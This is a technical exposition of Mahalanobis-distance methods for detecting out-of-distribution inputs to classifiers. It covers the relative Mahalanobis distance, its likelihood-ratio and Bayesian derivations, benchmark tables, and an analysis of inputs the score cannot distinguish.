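A drawback of sharing one covariance matrix is that the classes' true covariances may differ. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) compared the covariance matrices of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that they differed more than random sampling alone would explain. They then tested a related probabilistic detector with a separate matrix for each class, pulled towards a common one. Compared with a single shared matrix, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 89.8% to 90.6%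 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 79.3% to 70.7% on ImageNet-1K. Separate matrices may describe the classes better, but ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate them well.

### The original detector and the simpler one now in use

The detector that Lee and colleagues recommended adds two steps. First, it changes every pixel of the test image by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction shortens the distance to the nearest class. Then, at the end of every block of layers, it averages each channel over all positions and computes a distance, and it takes a weighted sum of these distances. The table shows what each step contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

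| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Distance in the penultimate layer | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With altered pixels | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With all layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

To get these gains, Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD set as the test images.

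Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector without OOD images, using ID images altered to fool the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on resized LSUN images, this lowered the AUROC from 98.2% to 82.3%, still above the softmax baseline of 75.8%.

Tuning on the wrong OOD set can be worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the detector for the same kind of network on SVHN and got an AUROC of 43.4% on LSUN, which is below chance. Weights that suit SVHN's house numbers can evidently emphasise layers that are misleading for LSUN's photographs of scenes.

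*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that researchers have since switched to using the penultimate layer alone, and *MahaVar* (2026) describes this version as the basic method. This version needs no layer weights or OOD examples. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in their benchmark, and the penultimate-layer version did better. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 58.7% for near-OOD sets and 69.4% for far-OOD sets, compared with 46.3% and 66.0% for the multi-layer version. From here on, "the Mahalanobis distance" means the penultimate-layer version.

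### Identical ellipsoids

All points at the same Mahalanobis distance from a class mean form an ellipsoid. Because the classes share one covariance matrix, their ellipsoids have the same shape, size and orientation. A point counts as normal if it lies inside at least one of these ellipsoids, and the threshold sets their size. Like the Gram-matrix boxes, this normal region is bounded in every direction.

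Müller and Hein split the assumption into two parts: that the features of each class are Gaussian, and that all classes have the same covariance. Both are doubtful. Because logits are weighted sums of the features, the predicted class depends largely on the feature vector's direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi illustrate this with a digit classifier that has only two penultimate features. Its classes stretch out from the centre in different directions, like the spokes of a wheel, so no single covariance fits them all.

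The fit also varies between large networks. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. They measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones, where 0 means perfect agreement. The value was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for a ViT trained with carefully chosen augmentation. With NINCO as the near-OOD set, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2 and 31.3% on the ViT, although SwinV2 is the more accurate classifier. Scaling the feature vectors to length one reduces the mismatch.

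### The distance as a sum over directions

A poor fit does not by itself explain which OOD images the score misses. For that, it helps to split the distance into separate contributions. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, along which the data vary independently of each other in the sense of having no correlation. The variance along each direction is the corresponding eigenvalue λ₁, λ₂, …, usually listed from largest to smallest. In these terms, the distance becomes

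MDₖ(z) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d, where l_d = v_dᵀ(z − μₖ)

Here l_d is the image's coordinate along direction d, measured from the class mean. The formula squares each coordinate, divides it by the variance in that direction and adds up the results.

In the two-feature example, the eigenvectors are the two diagonals, with variances of 9 and 1. The difference (3, 3) lies along the first diagonal and has a squared coordinate of 18, so the distance is 18/9 = 2. The difference (3, −3) lies along the second diagonal and has the same squared coordinate, so the distance is 18/1 = 18.

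Dividing by the variance has two effects. It magnifies small shifts in directions where the training features hardly vary. A shift of 0.5 adds 25 to the distance if the variance is 0.01, but only 0.01 if the variance is 25. It also makes every direction contribute equally, on average, to the scores of training images. When the distance is measured from an image's own class mean, the average of l_d² over the training images is λ_d, so each direction contributes exactly 1 on average, however small its variance. The average total for a network with 512 features is therefore 512.

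### Why the distance detects far-OOD inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the score's success on far-OOD inputs doesn't come from measuring how well an image fits a class, even though Lee and colleagues derived the score from a classifier. They examined a 512-feature ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, in which a few directions account for almost all the variance. A simple classifier using only the nine directions with the largest variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

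The low-variance directions barely help to tell the classes apart, but they are very useful for detecting the house-number images in SVHN. These images varied more than CIFAR-10 images even along those directions, and the Mahalanobis distance magnified the difference by dividing by the small eigenvalues.

Kamoi and Kobayashi introduced the partial Mahalanobis distance to measure this effect. It sums the contributions of only some directions. The first nine directions gave an AUROC of 88.1% against SVHN, slightly below the 89.3% of ordinary Euclidean distance. Directions 10 to 512 gave 94.1%, about the same as the full distance at 93.9%.

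They also tested a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the classes by fitting one Gaussian to all the training features and measuring the distance from their mean. It had the same AUROC, 93.9%, so using the classes made no difference in this test.

If the Mahalanobis distance and class confidence capture different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, which is based on softmax probabilities, to the multi-layer version of the marginal distance, and tuned the detectors on SVHN. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on LSUN, the AUROC was 81.1% with ODIN, 88.1% with the marginal distance and 96.9% with both. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4%.

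### Why it misses near-OOD inputs

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) applied the same decomposition to a harder case. They trained a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than a standard ResNet, on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 75%, compared with 80.1% for the softmax baseline.

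OOD images had clearly larger average contributions than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, the averages were about the same. Ren and colleagues suggest that the first 120 directions carry the features that distinguish one kind of object from another, while the rest carry features that all such photographs share. They call this a conjecture and support it with a small simulation in which only one direction separates the groups.

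The remaining directions make detection worse because their contributions vary from image to image. If they added the same amount to every score, the ranking of the images would not change. As a rough illustration, suppose that a network has 640 independent directions, as many as this Wide ResNet has features. In 120 of them, OOD images contribute 1.5 on average instead of 1, which adds 60 to their total score. With Gaussian features, those 120 directions alone would give an AUROC of about 98%. The other 520 leave the average gap at 60, but their random variation spreads out both groups of scores so that they overlap more, and the AUROC falls to about 87%.

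Ren and colleagues tested the two alternative distances on the same pair of datasets. As they included more directions in the partial distance, starting with those of largest variance, the AUROC rose to a peak of 79.7% at 76 directions and then fell. They found the best number of directions by trying every possible value on the OOD test images, which a user of the detector would not have. Even the peak AUROC was slightly below that of the softmax baseline. When they instead left out the directions with the largest variance, the AUROC fell.

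The marginal distance reached only 52.9%, barely above chance. A likely reason is that an unfamiliar object can share features with several known classes. Its feature vector then falls between them, far from each class mean but not far from the overall mean.

The table sets the two tests side by side.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 89.9% | 80.1% |
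| Full Mahalanobis distance | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Partial, largest variance | 88.1% (9 directions) | 79.7% (76 directions) |
| Marginal distance | 93.9% | 52.9% |

The useful signal lies in the low-variance directions in the far-OOD test, where the classes hardly matter, but in the high-variance directions in the near-OOD test, where they matter a great deal. The two tests also use different networks and training data, so how far the OOD inputs are from the training set may not explain the whole contrast. The problem was much milder with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The full distance had an AUROC of 88.5%, close to the softmax baseline's 89.3%, and the marginal distance had 83.8%.

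Ren and colleagues address this with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. The subtraction removes most of what the shared directions contribute.

### The useful directions depend on the network

The split at 120 directions describes one network, and others behave differently. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer trained on a large general collection of images, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 67.2% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. After they trained the network further on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose to 94.4%, above the softmax baseline of 92.3%. They suspect that the further training made most features distinguish between kinds of object, leaving few shared directions to obscure the signal.

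*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) measured detection with only the first or only the last directions for several networks trained on large image collections. Some networks needed just a few high-variance directions to come close to their best result, while others needed almost all of them. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions. *MaRS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical images, using residuals instead of features. Relative to the normal variation, OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. A fixed rule for dropping low-variance directions would therefore improve some detectors but make others much worse.

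Low-variance directions also don't guarantee that the Mahalanobis distance will detect far-OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 networks and measured a far-OOD AUROC of 69.4%, well below the softmax baseline's 77.8%. Linderman and colleagues obtained nearly the same figure for the distance, 69.3%. But for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, they measured 92.6%, against 86.3% for softmax.

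Training on a narrow range of images can make the signal disappear. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. Features that all the training images share do not help such a network distinguish its classes, so training tends to suppress them. Even images of a completely different kind then produce almost no signal in the low-variance directions.

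Dividing by a tiny variance could still magnify the little signal that remains, but engineers often add a small constant to every eigenvalue so that the covariance matrix can be inverted reliably, and this limits the magnification. In these tests, the FPR95 could stay above 50% even after extreme changes of subject.

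## The relative Mahalanobis distance, step by step

The relative Mahalanobis distance removes the random variation that shared directions add to an image's distance. Ren and colleagues subtract the distance to the background Gaussian, which they fit to all training features regardless of class. In a direction that all classes share, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian have nearly the same mean and variance. That direction therefore adds almost the same amount to both distances, and the subtraction nearly cancels it.

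### Computing the score

The procedure extends the one for the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Compute the class means μₖ and the shared covariance matrix C as before.
2. Compute the mean μ₀ of all N training vectors and the covariance around it:

   C₀ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ₀)(zᵢ − μ₀)ᵀ

3. For a new image with feature vector z, compute the distance MDₖ(z) to every class and the background distance:

   MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

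4. Subtract the background distance from each class distance:

   RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

5. Take the smallest of these differences as the score. A large value marks the image as unusual.

The background distance is the marginal Mahalanobis distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi tested as a detector. On its own, it was barely better than chance for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but here it is used only to correct another score. For a given image, it is the same for every class, so subtracting it changes how images rank but not which class is nearest. The resulting score can be negative.

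The score has no settings to tune, unlike the partial distance, which requires choosing how many directions to include. It needs only one more mean and one more covariance matrix than the standard Mahalanobis distance. Linderman and colleagues point out that stretching or rotating the feature space leaves the score unchanged, because both distances use the features' own spread as their unit.

The two covariance matrices need to be estimated the same way, however. The `detectors` library offers several ways to estimate the class covariance, some of which shrink the matrix towards a simpler one to make it more stable, but it always computes the background covariance directly from the data. Suppose shrinkage raises the variance of a shared direction from 0.01 to 0.02 in the class matrix only. That direction's contribution to an image's class distance then halves while its contribution to the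 background distance stays the same, so half of the unwanted variation remains in the score.

The method also needs at least two classes. With only one, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are identical, and every image scores zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapts the method to models without classes that turn one text into another, such as summarisers. It fits one Gaussian to the training data and the background Gaussian to a broader range of text. The score then measures how close an input is to the training domain compared with other domains.

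### A simulation with one useful coordinate

Ren and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with 1,024 independent coordinates. Two classes have their means at −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and at 0 in all others. The two OOD groups have their means at −3 and +3 in the first coordinate and match the classes in the others. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every coordinate for all groups. Each class has 10,000 training points, and the test uses 100 points from each class and 100 from each OOD group.

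The first coordinate alone would separate the groups perfectly. An OOD point near 3 is about 2, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, so this coordinate adds about 8² + 1 = 65 to the point's class distance. The extra 1 comes from the point's own random variation. For an in-distribution point, the coordinate adds 1 on average.

The background Gaussian is wider in this coordinate because it has to cover both classes. Its variance is the variance within a class plus the variance of the class means, 0.25² + 1² = 1.0625. An OOD point contributes (3² + 0.25²)/1.0625 ≈ 8.5 to the background distance, and an in-distribution point again contributes 1. In the other 1,023 coordinates, the two Gaussians are the same.

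| Average contribution | ID points | OOD points |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, class distance | 1 | 65 |
| First coordinate, background distance | 1 | 8.5 |
| Other coordinates, class distance | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Other coordinates, background distance | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | **1,024** | **1,088** |
| **Relative Mahalanobis distance** | **0** | **56.5** |

The mean Mahalanobis distances of ID and OOD points differ by 64, but the standard deviation is about 45 for ID points and 48 for OOD points. Almost all of this spread comes from the useless coordinates. Two bell curves with these means and standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 83%. Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%.

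In the relative distance, the contributions of the useless coordinates cancel for each point, which removes both their average and their random variation. The standard deviation falls to about 1.4 for ID points and 15 for OOD points. The gap shrinks from 64 to 56.5 because the OOD points are somewhat unusual under the background Gaussian too. This loss is negligible compared with the reduction in noise, and the measured AUROC was 100%.

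Ren and colleagues then trained a one-layer neural network on the two classes and computed both distances from its features. The groups again overlapped under the Mahalanobis distance and separated perfectly under the relative one.

The simulation favours the method because every coordinate is either fully informative or the same for both groups, and the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. On the features of the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the same subtraction raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

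### Why the difference is a likelihood ratio

The subtraction also has a statistical interpretation. A Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance C has the log density

log pₖ(z) = −½ MDₖ(z) − ½ log|C| − (D/2) log 2π

where D is the number of features and |C| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the volume that the Gaussian covers. The background density p₀ has the same form with μ₀ and C₀. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

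RMDₖ(z) = −2 log [pₖ(z)/p₀(z)] + log|C₀| − log|C|

The last two terms are the same for every image, so they affect neither the ranking nor the AUROC. The class with the smallest RMDₖ is therefore the one under which the image is most probable relative to the background.

The constants affect how to read a single RMD value. In the simulation they add up to log 17 ≈ 2.8, so a point is equally probable under both Gaussians when its RMD is 2.8 rather than 0. The average log ratio is +1.4 for ID points and −27 for OOD points. Ren and colleagues write that it should be nearly zero for OOD points because neither Gaussian fits them, but their own histograms are consistent with a negative ratio. The ratio is negative because the narrow class Gaussian fits OOD points far worse than the other Gaussian does, although both fit badly.

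A ratio of two densities is a better basis for a score than one density alone. Zhang and Wischik (2022) illustrate this in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* with a single number as the input. Suppose ID and OOD values both follow normal distributions around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID values and, say, 0.1 for OOD values. The OOD values then lie where the ID density is highest. A detector that flags values of low ID density gets an AUROC of 6%, far below chance, even if it knows that density perfectly. A detector that uses the ratio of the two densities flags values very close to 0 and gets 94%.

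If both densities are known, thresholding this likelihood ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs for any given share of false alarms, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

Nobody knows the OOD density, so a detector has to use a stand-in. Zhang and Wischik show that many scores differ mainly in which stand-in they use. Using the ID density alone is the same as dividing it by a constant, which treats OOD inputs as equally likely everywhere. The Mahalanobis distance assumes such a constant density in feature space. The relative distance instead assumes that OOD features scatter broadly around the training features, which is more plausible for near-OOD inputs. The lemma gives no guarantee for OOD inputs that follow a distribution other than the assumed one.

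### The idea's origin in generative models

The idea of a background model comes from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Ren, Liu and colleagues trained a generative model, which learns how probable each possible input is, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The model gave the digits higher probabilities than the clothing, so flagging inputs of low probability gave an AUROC of 9.1%.

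They traced this to the empty pixels around the objects. Such pixels are easy to predict, and a digit leaves more of the picture empty than a shirt does. The share of empty pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability. In their account, an input consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which carries the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, the probability is a product:

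p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S)

To isolate the second factor, they trained another model of the same design on damaged copies of the training data, usually with 10% to 20% of the values replaced at random. The damage destroys the shapes but preserves general properties such as the amount of empty space. Dividing the first model's probability by the second's cancels the background factor if both models have learned it equally well. The AUROC rose from 9.1% to 99.6%, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

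A harder test used DNA from bacteria. A classifier that identifies bacteria will be given sequences from species that were still undescribed when it was trained. Ren, Liu and colleagues simulated this by splitting bacterial classes by year of discovery. They treated ten classes known before 2011 as in-distribution, used 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 to choose settings, and used 60 later ones as the OOD test set. Each input was a sequence of 250 DNA letters. The model's probabilities depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is known. Correcting for this with a background model raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%.

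*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that this method needs a second round of training and depends on both models capturing the background equally well. The relative Mahalanobis distance largely avoids both problems. Simple formulas give its two Gaussians from the same feature vectors, without damaged copies, and the Gaussians automatically agree in any direction where the class means coincide.

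### Results with and without pre-training

Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance only on near-OOD tasks, in three kinds of setting. In the first, they trained networks from scratch on the ID data. In the second, they used features from pre-trained networks, most of which others had trained on large general collections. In the third, they fine-tuned these networks, training them further on the ID classes.

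The pre-trained image networks were a vision transformer (ViT), a ResNet called BiT, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. For text and DNA, they used BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. They pre-trained the DNA version themselves on unlabelled bacterial sequences. The text task used CLINC, a collection of user requests sorted by intent, and counted requests outside the supported intents as OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent. Networks without fine-tuning have no softmax score because they have no classification layer for these classes.

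| Network | ID against OOD | MD | RMD | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Convolutional, from scratch | Bacterial DNA | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| ViT, pre-trained | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| ViT, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 89.7 | – |
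| BiT, pre-trained | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 84.6 | – |
| BiT, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 89.9 | – |
| CLIP, pre-trained | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 81.8 | – |
| CLIP, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT, pre-trained | Bacterial DNA | 48.5 | 60.4 | – |
| BERT, pre-trained | CLINC intents | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
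| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| BiT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Bacterial DNA | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC intents | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

The table leaves out the fine-tuned BiT on CIFAR-100 because the paper gives the same two distance results before and after fine-tuning, probably by mistake.

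For networks trained from scratch, the relative distance clearly beats the plain one in two of three tests. It beats the softmax baseline by much less, between 0.4 and 2.5 points. The subtraction mainly corrects a score that was worse than the baseline.

The gains are largest for pre-trained networks without fine-tuning, where the relative distance performs better in every comparison, by 3 to 17 points. Most of these networks have learned features for a wide range of inputs, and many of those features are irrelevant to the classes being tested. The relative distance is also convenient for these networks because it needs only labelled examples and no further training.

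After fine-tuning, the advantage disappears or reverses in every test except the one on bacterial DNA. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning leaves few shared directions, which would give the subtraction little to remove. They also mention that the network may learn to separate foreground from background by itself, but they tested neither explanation. The reversal is about one point for the ViT, which is consistent with the subtraction removing a little signal and hardly any noise.

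On the DNA task, the earlier likelihood ratio method from 2019 reached 75.5%, more than the relative distance achieves with either network. But it requires two generative models in addition to the classifier, and Ren, Liu and colleagues chose its settings using examples of other unknown bacteria.

The correction also works with densities other than Gaussians. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, learned models that can represent more complicated densities. The class densities alone had an AUROC of 76.1%, and dividing by a background density raised it to 78.3%. The flows did slightly better than the Gaussians when neither used the correction, but worse when both did.

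### Detection can decline as training continues

The Mahalanobis distance's weak result on bacterial DNA depends on when training stops. After 50,000 steps, the convolutional network had a test accuracy of 82.2%, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 66.2%. After 500,000 steps, the accuracy rose to 85.7%, but the AUROC dropped to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

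The Mahalanobis distance's performance fell even more steeply during BERT's fine-tuning. It peaked at 77.5%, when the network's test accuracy was 84.0%, and ended at 55.9%. The peak is higher than the relative distance's final 72.0%, so part of the relative distance's advantage on this task comes from comparing the scores at the end of training. That comparison is still the more realistic one, because finding the peak requires OOD examples and stopping there gives a less accurate classifier.

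Later work found that such declines are common and affect other scores too. *Average of Pruning* (2023) divides the training of image classifiers into three stages. The AUROC first rises, then falls while the test error is still improving, and finally fluctuates although the test error is stable. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022), longer fine-tuning of text classifiers made detection worse for every combination of score and network except the Mahalanobis distance on one network, even though the validation loss showed no overfitting. The Mahalanobis distance therefore does not always decline either. Longer fine-tuning hurt the false positive rate more than the AUROC.

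A more accurate classifier does not always give better detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The AUROC, averaged over 21 scores including both Mahalanobis distances, rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard training method, and fell slightly above that. The steady curve that Ren and colleagues show for the relative distance is a reason to prefer that score, but it comes from a single network, so each newly trained network still needs testing.

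### The same score from a model of unseen classes

Linderman and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, arrive at nearly the same score from a different starting point. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that sets no limit on the number of classes. Under this model, every new image belongs either to one of the known classes or to a class that has no members yet. Each possibility has a weight:

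- known class k: Nₖ p(z | class k)
- new class: α p(z)

Here Nₖ is the number of training images in class k, and p(z | class k) is the density the model predicts for that class given those images. The density p(z) describes a class about which nothing is known, averaged over all the classes possible under the model. The constant α controls how readily the model assigns an image to a new class. The probability that the image is OOD is the second weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

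If every class has n training images, the log odds that an image belongs to a known class are

log Σₖ exp(λₖ) − log(α/n), with λₖ = log [p(z | class k)/p(z)]

Each λₖ is a log likelihood ratio, as in the relative Mahalanobis distance. The constant α shifts the log odds of all images equally, so it only acts as a threshold.

Suppose that every class is Gaussian with covariance C, and that the class means themselves come from a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance B. An image from a new class then has covariance B + C, because its class mean varies around μ₀ with covariance B and the image varies around that mean with covariance C. If B is the covariance of the known class means and the classes are equally large, B + C equals C₀, so the density of a new class is the background Gaussian. With many training images per class, the density of a known class approaches the Gaussian with mean μₖ and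 covariance C, and λₖ approaches −½ RMDₖ plus a constant.

In this derivation, the background Gaussian describes an image from a class that the network was not trained on, but whose mean and spread arise in a similar way to those of the known classes. This meaning is more specific than "all the training data" and is close to the definition of near-OOD.

The relative distance uses only the best-fitting class, while the mixture adds up the evidence from all classes. If one class clearly fits best, the two agree. If all K classes fit equally well, the mixture's value is higher by log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Linderman and colleagues consider this an advantage of the mixture, because an image that fits several known classes is less likely to come from a new one.

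Linderman and colleagues' formal proof of the connection is narrower than the derivation above. It uses C₀ in place of B and requires the spread within classes to be tiny compared with the overall spread in every direction. No network with more features than classes meets this condition. The ten class means of CIFAR-10 differ along at most nine directions, so the two spreads are equal in the other 503 directions of ResNet-18. In their experiments on the CIFAR sets, however, they used the covariance of the class means, and the AUROC of the mixture matched that of the relative distance to within 0.01 points.

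### Letting the classes differ in spread

The mixture assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix, but other assumptions are possible. Linderman and colleagues use hierarchical priors, which let each class have its own covariance matrix but pull it towards the shared one, so that a class needs fewer images of its own. An algorithm estimates the strength of this pull from the training data. An infinitely strong pull gives the shared matrix again.

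They tested three versions:

- **Full:** every class has a complete covariance matrix. For a vision transformer with 768 features and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this means about 295 million distinct entries, compared with 295,296 for a single shared matrix.
- **Diagonal:** the features first undergo a rescaling and rotation that removes correlations within the average class. Each class then needs only 768 variances, and the strength of the pull can differ between directions.
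- **Coupled diagonal:** each class also has one factor that scales all its variances together. Linderman and colleagues added it because ImageNet classes with an above-average variance in one direction tended to have one in most others too.

On artificial data with two features, ten classes and 20 training points per class, these models beat the relative distance when the classes' covariances differed strongly. They also beat a version of the relative distance with a separate covariance estimate for each class, but this advantage shrank with more training points.

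The results on real images were less consistent. The table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent on the OpenOOD benchmark. The models are ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets and a vision transformer for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 80.0 / 92.6 |
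| Mixture, full | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the full version also gains about one point on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, the coupled version gains one point on near-OOD images but loses almost two on far-OOD images. It also describes the known classes less well. Assigning test images to the most probable class is 76.5% accurate, compared with 80.4% for the relative distance.

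None of the three versions beats the relative distance on CIFAR-100. This is surprising because results on artificial data suggested that the hierarchical models would help most when examples are scarce, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class for 512 features. Among the real datasets, the full version helped only on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class.

Linderman and colleagues reduced the ImageNet features to fewer dimensions before fitting the models, to check whether the full version had too many values to estimate. The full version's AUROC stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, while the two diagonal versions did considerably better, especially on near-OOD images. The best covariance model therefore depends on the dataset, and choosing it reliably would require OOD examples, which the relative distance does not need.

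## What the relative distance cannot see

An unfamiliar input can be unusual in directions that all classes share. The relative Mahalanobis distance then cancels this evidence along with the noise in those directions. A short derivation shows what information about the input remains.

### What remains after the subtraction

A training vector's difference from the overall mean has two parts: its difference from its own class mean, and the difference of that class mean from the overall mean. Over the whole training set, these parts are uncorrelated, so their covariances add up:

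C₀ = C + (1/N) Σₖ Nₖ (μₖ − μ₀)(μₖ − μ₀)ᵀ

The background covariance equals the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means, which Janiak and colleagues call the between-class scatter. This is exact if both covariance matrices use the divisor N, as Ren and colleagues define them.

The next step is to rescale feature space so that the within-class spread is 1 in every direction. As Linderman and colleagues note, this does not change the relative distance. Let w be the rescaled input and mₖ the rescaled class means, both measured from the overall mean:

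w = C^(−1/2) (z − μ₀), mₖ = C^(−1/2) (μₖ − μ₀)

In these coordinates, the within-class covariance is the identity matrix I. If B is the covariance of the rescaled class means, the background covariance is I + B. The two distances become

MDₖ = |w|² − 2 w·mₖ + |mₖ|²

MD₀ = wᵀ(I + B)⁻¹w

Subtracting the second from the first, and using I − (I + B)⁻¹ = B(I + B)⁻¹, gives

RMDₖ = −2 w·mₖ + |mₖ|² + wᵀB(I + B)⁻¹w

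The term |w|², which measures how far the input lies from the centre of the training data in all directions together, no longer appears. The first remaining term depends only on the input's position along mₖ, and the second is the same for every input. The third is a weighted sum over the eigenvectors of B:

wᵀB(I + B)⁻¹w = Σⱼ wⱼ² bⱼ/(1 + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the input's coordinate along the j-th eigenvector, and the eigenvalue bⱼ is the variance of the class means in that direction. If the class means coincide in that direction, bⱼ is zero and wⱼ has no effect on the relative distance.

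The relative distance thus depends only on the input's projection onto the class-mean subspace, the directions in which the rescaled class means differ. With K classes, this subspace has at most K − 1 dimensions, because the means' weighted average is zero. An input that projects close to a class mean gets a normal score, however far it lies from the training data in other directions.

This also makes the score more similar to softmax than one would expect from its origin. Lee and colleagues assumed Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and a classifier built on that assumption computes its logits from the products w·mₖ. Those products determine the input's position in the class-mean subspace and therefore its relative distance, so two inputs that receive the same probabilities have the same relative distance. The score still improves on the maximum probability, because it also rises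 when the evidence for a class is implausibly strong.

### An outlier with a normal score

The two-class simulation by Ren and colleagues is a counterexample. Only the first coordinate separates the classes, and dividing it by the within-class standard deviation of 0.25 moves the class means from −1 and +1 to −4 and +4, so the variance of the means is 16.

An input at exactly +1 in the class coordinate could be at 5 in one shared coordinate, which is 20 standard deviations from the mean. The shared coordinate would add 20² = 400 to the Mahalanobis distance. The distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 45, so this input's distance would be nearly nine standard deviations above their average and would exceed any reasonable threshold.

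The same coordinate adds 400 to the background distance, so it adds nothing to the relative distance. The input's score is 16 × 16/17 − 2 × 16 + 16 ≈ −0.9, slightly more normal than the average of 0 for familiar inputs. Moving the input to 200 standard deviations would not change this score. If the means were estimated from 10,000 points per class, chance differences in the shared coordinate would typically move the original outlier's score by only about 0.02.

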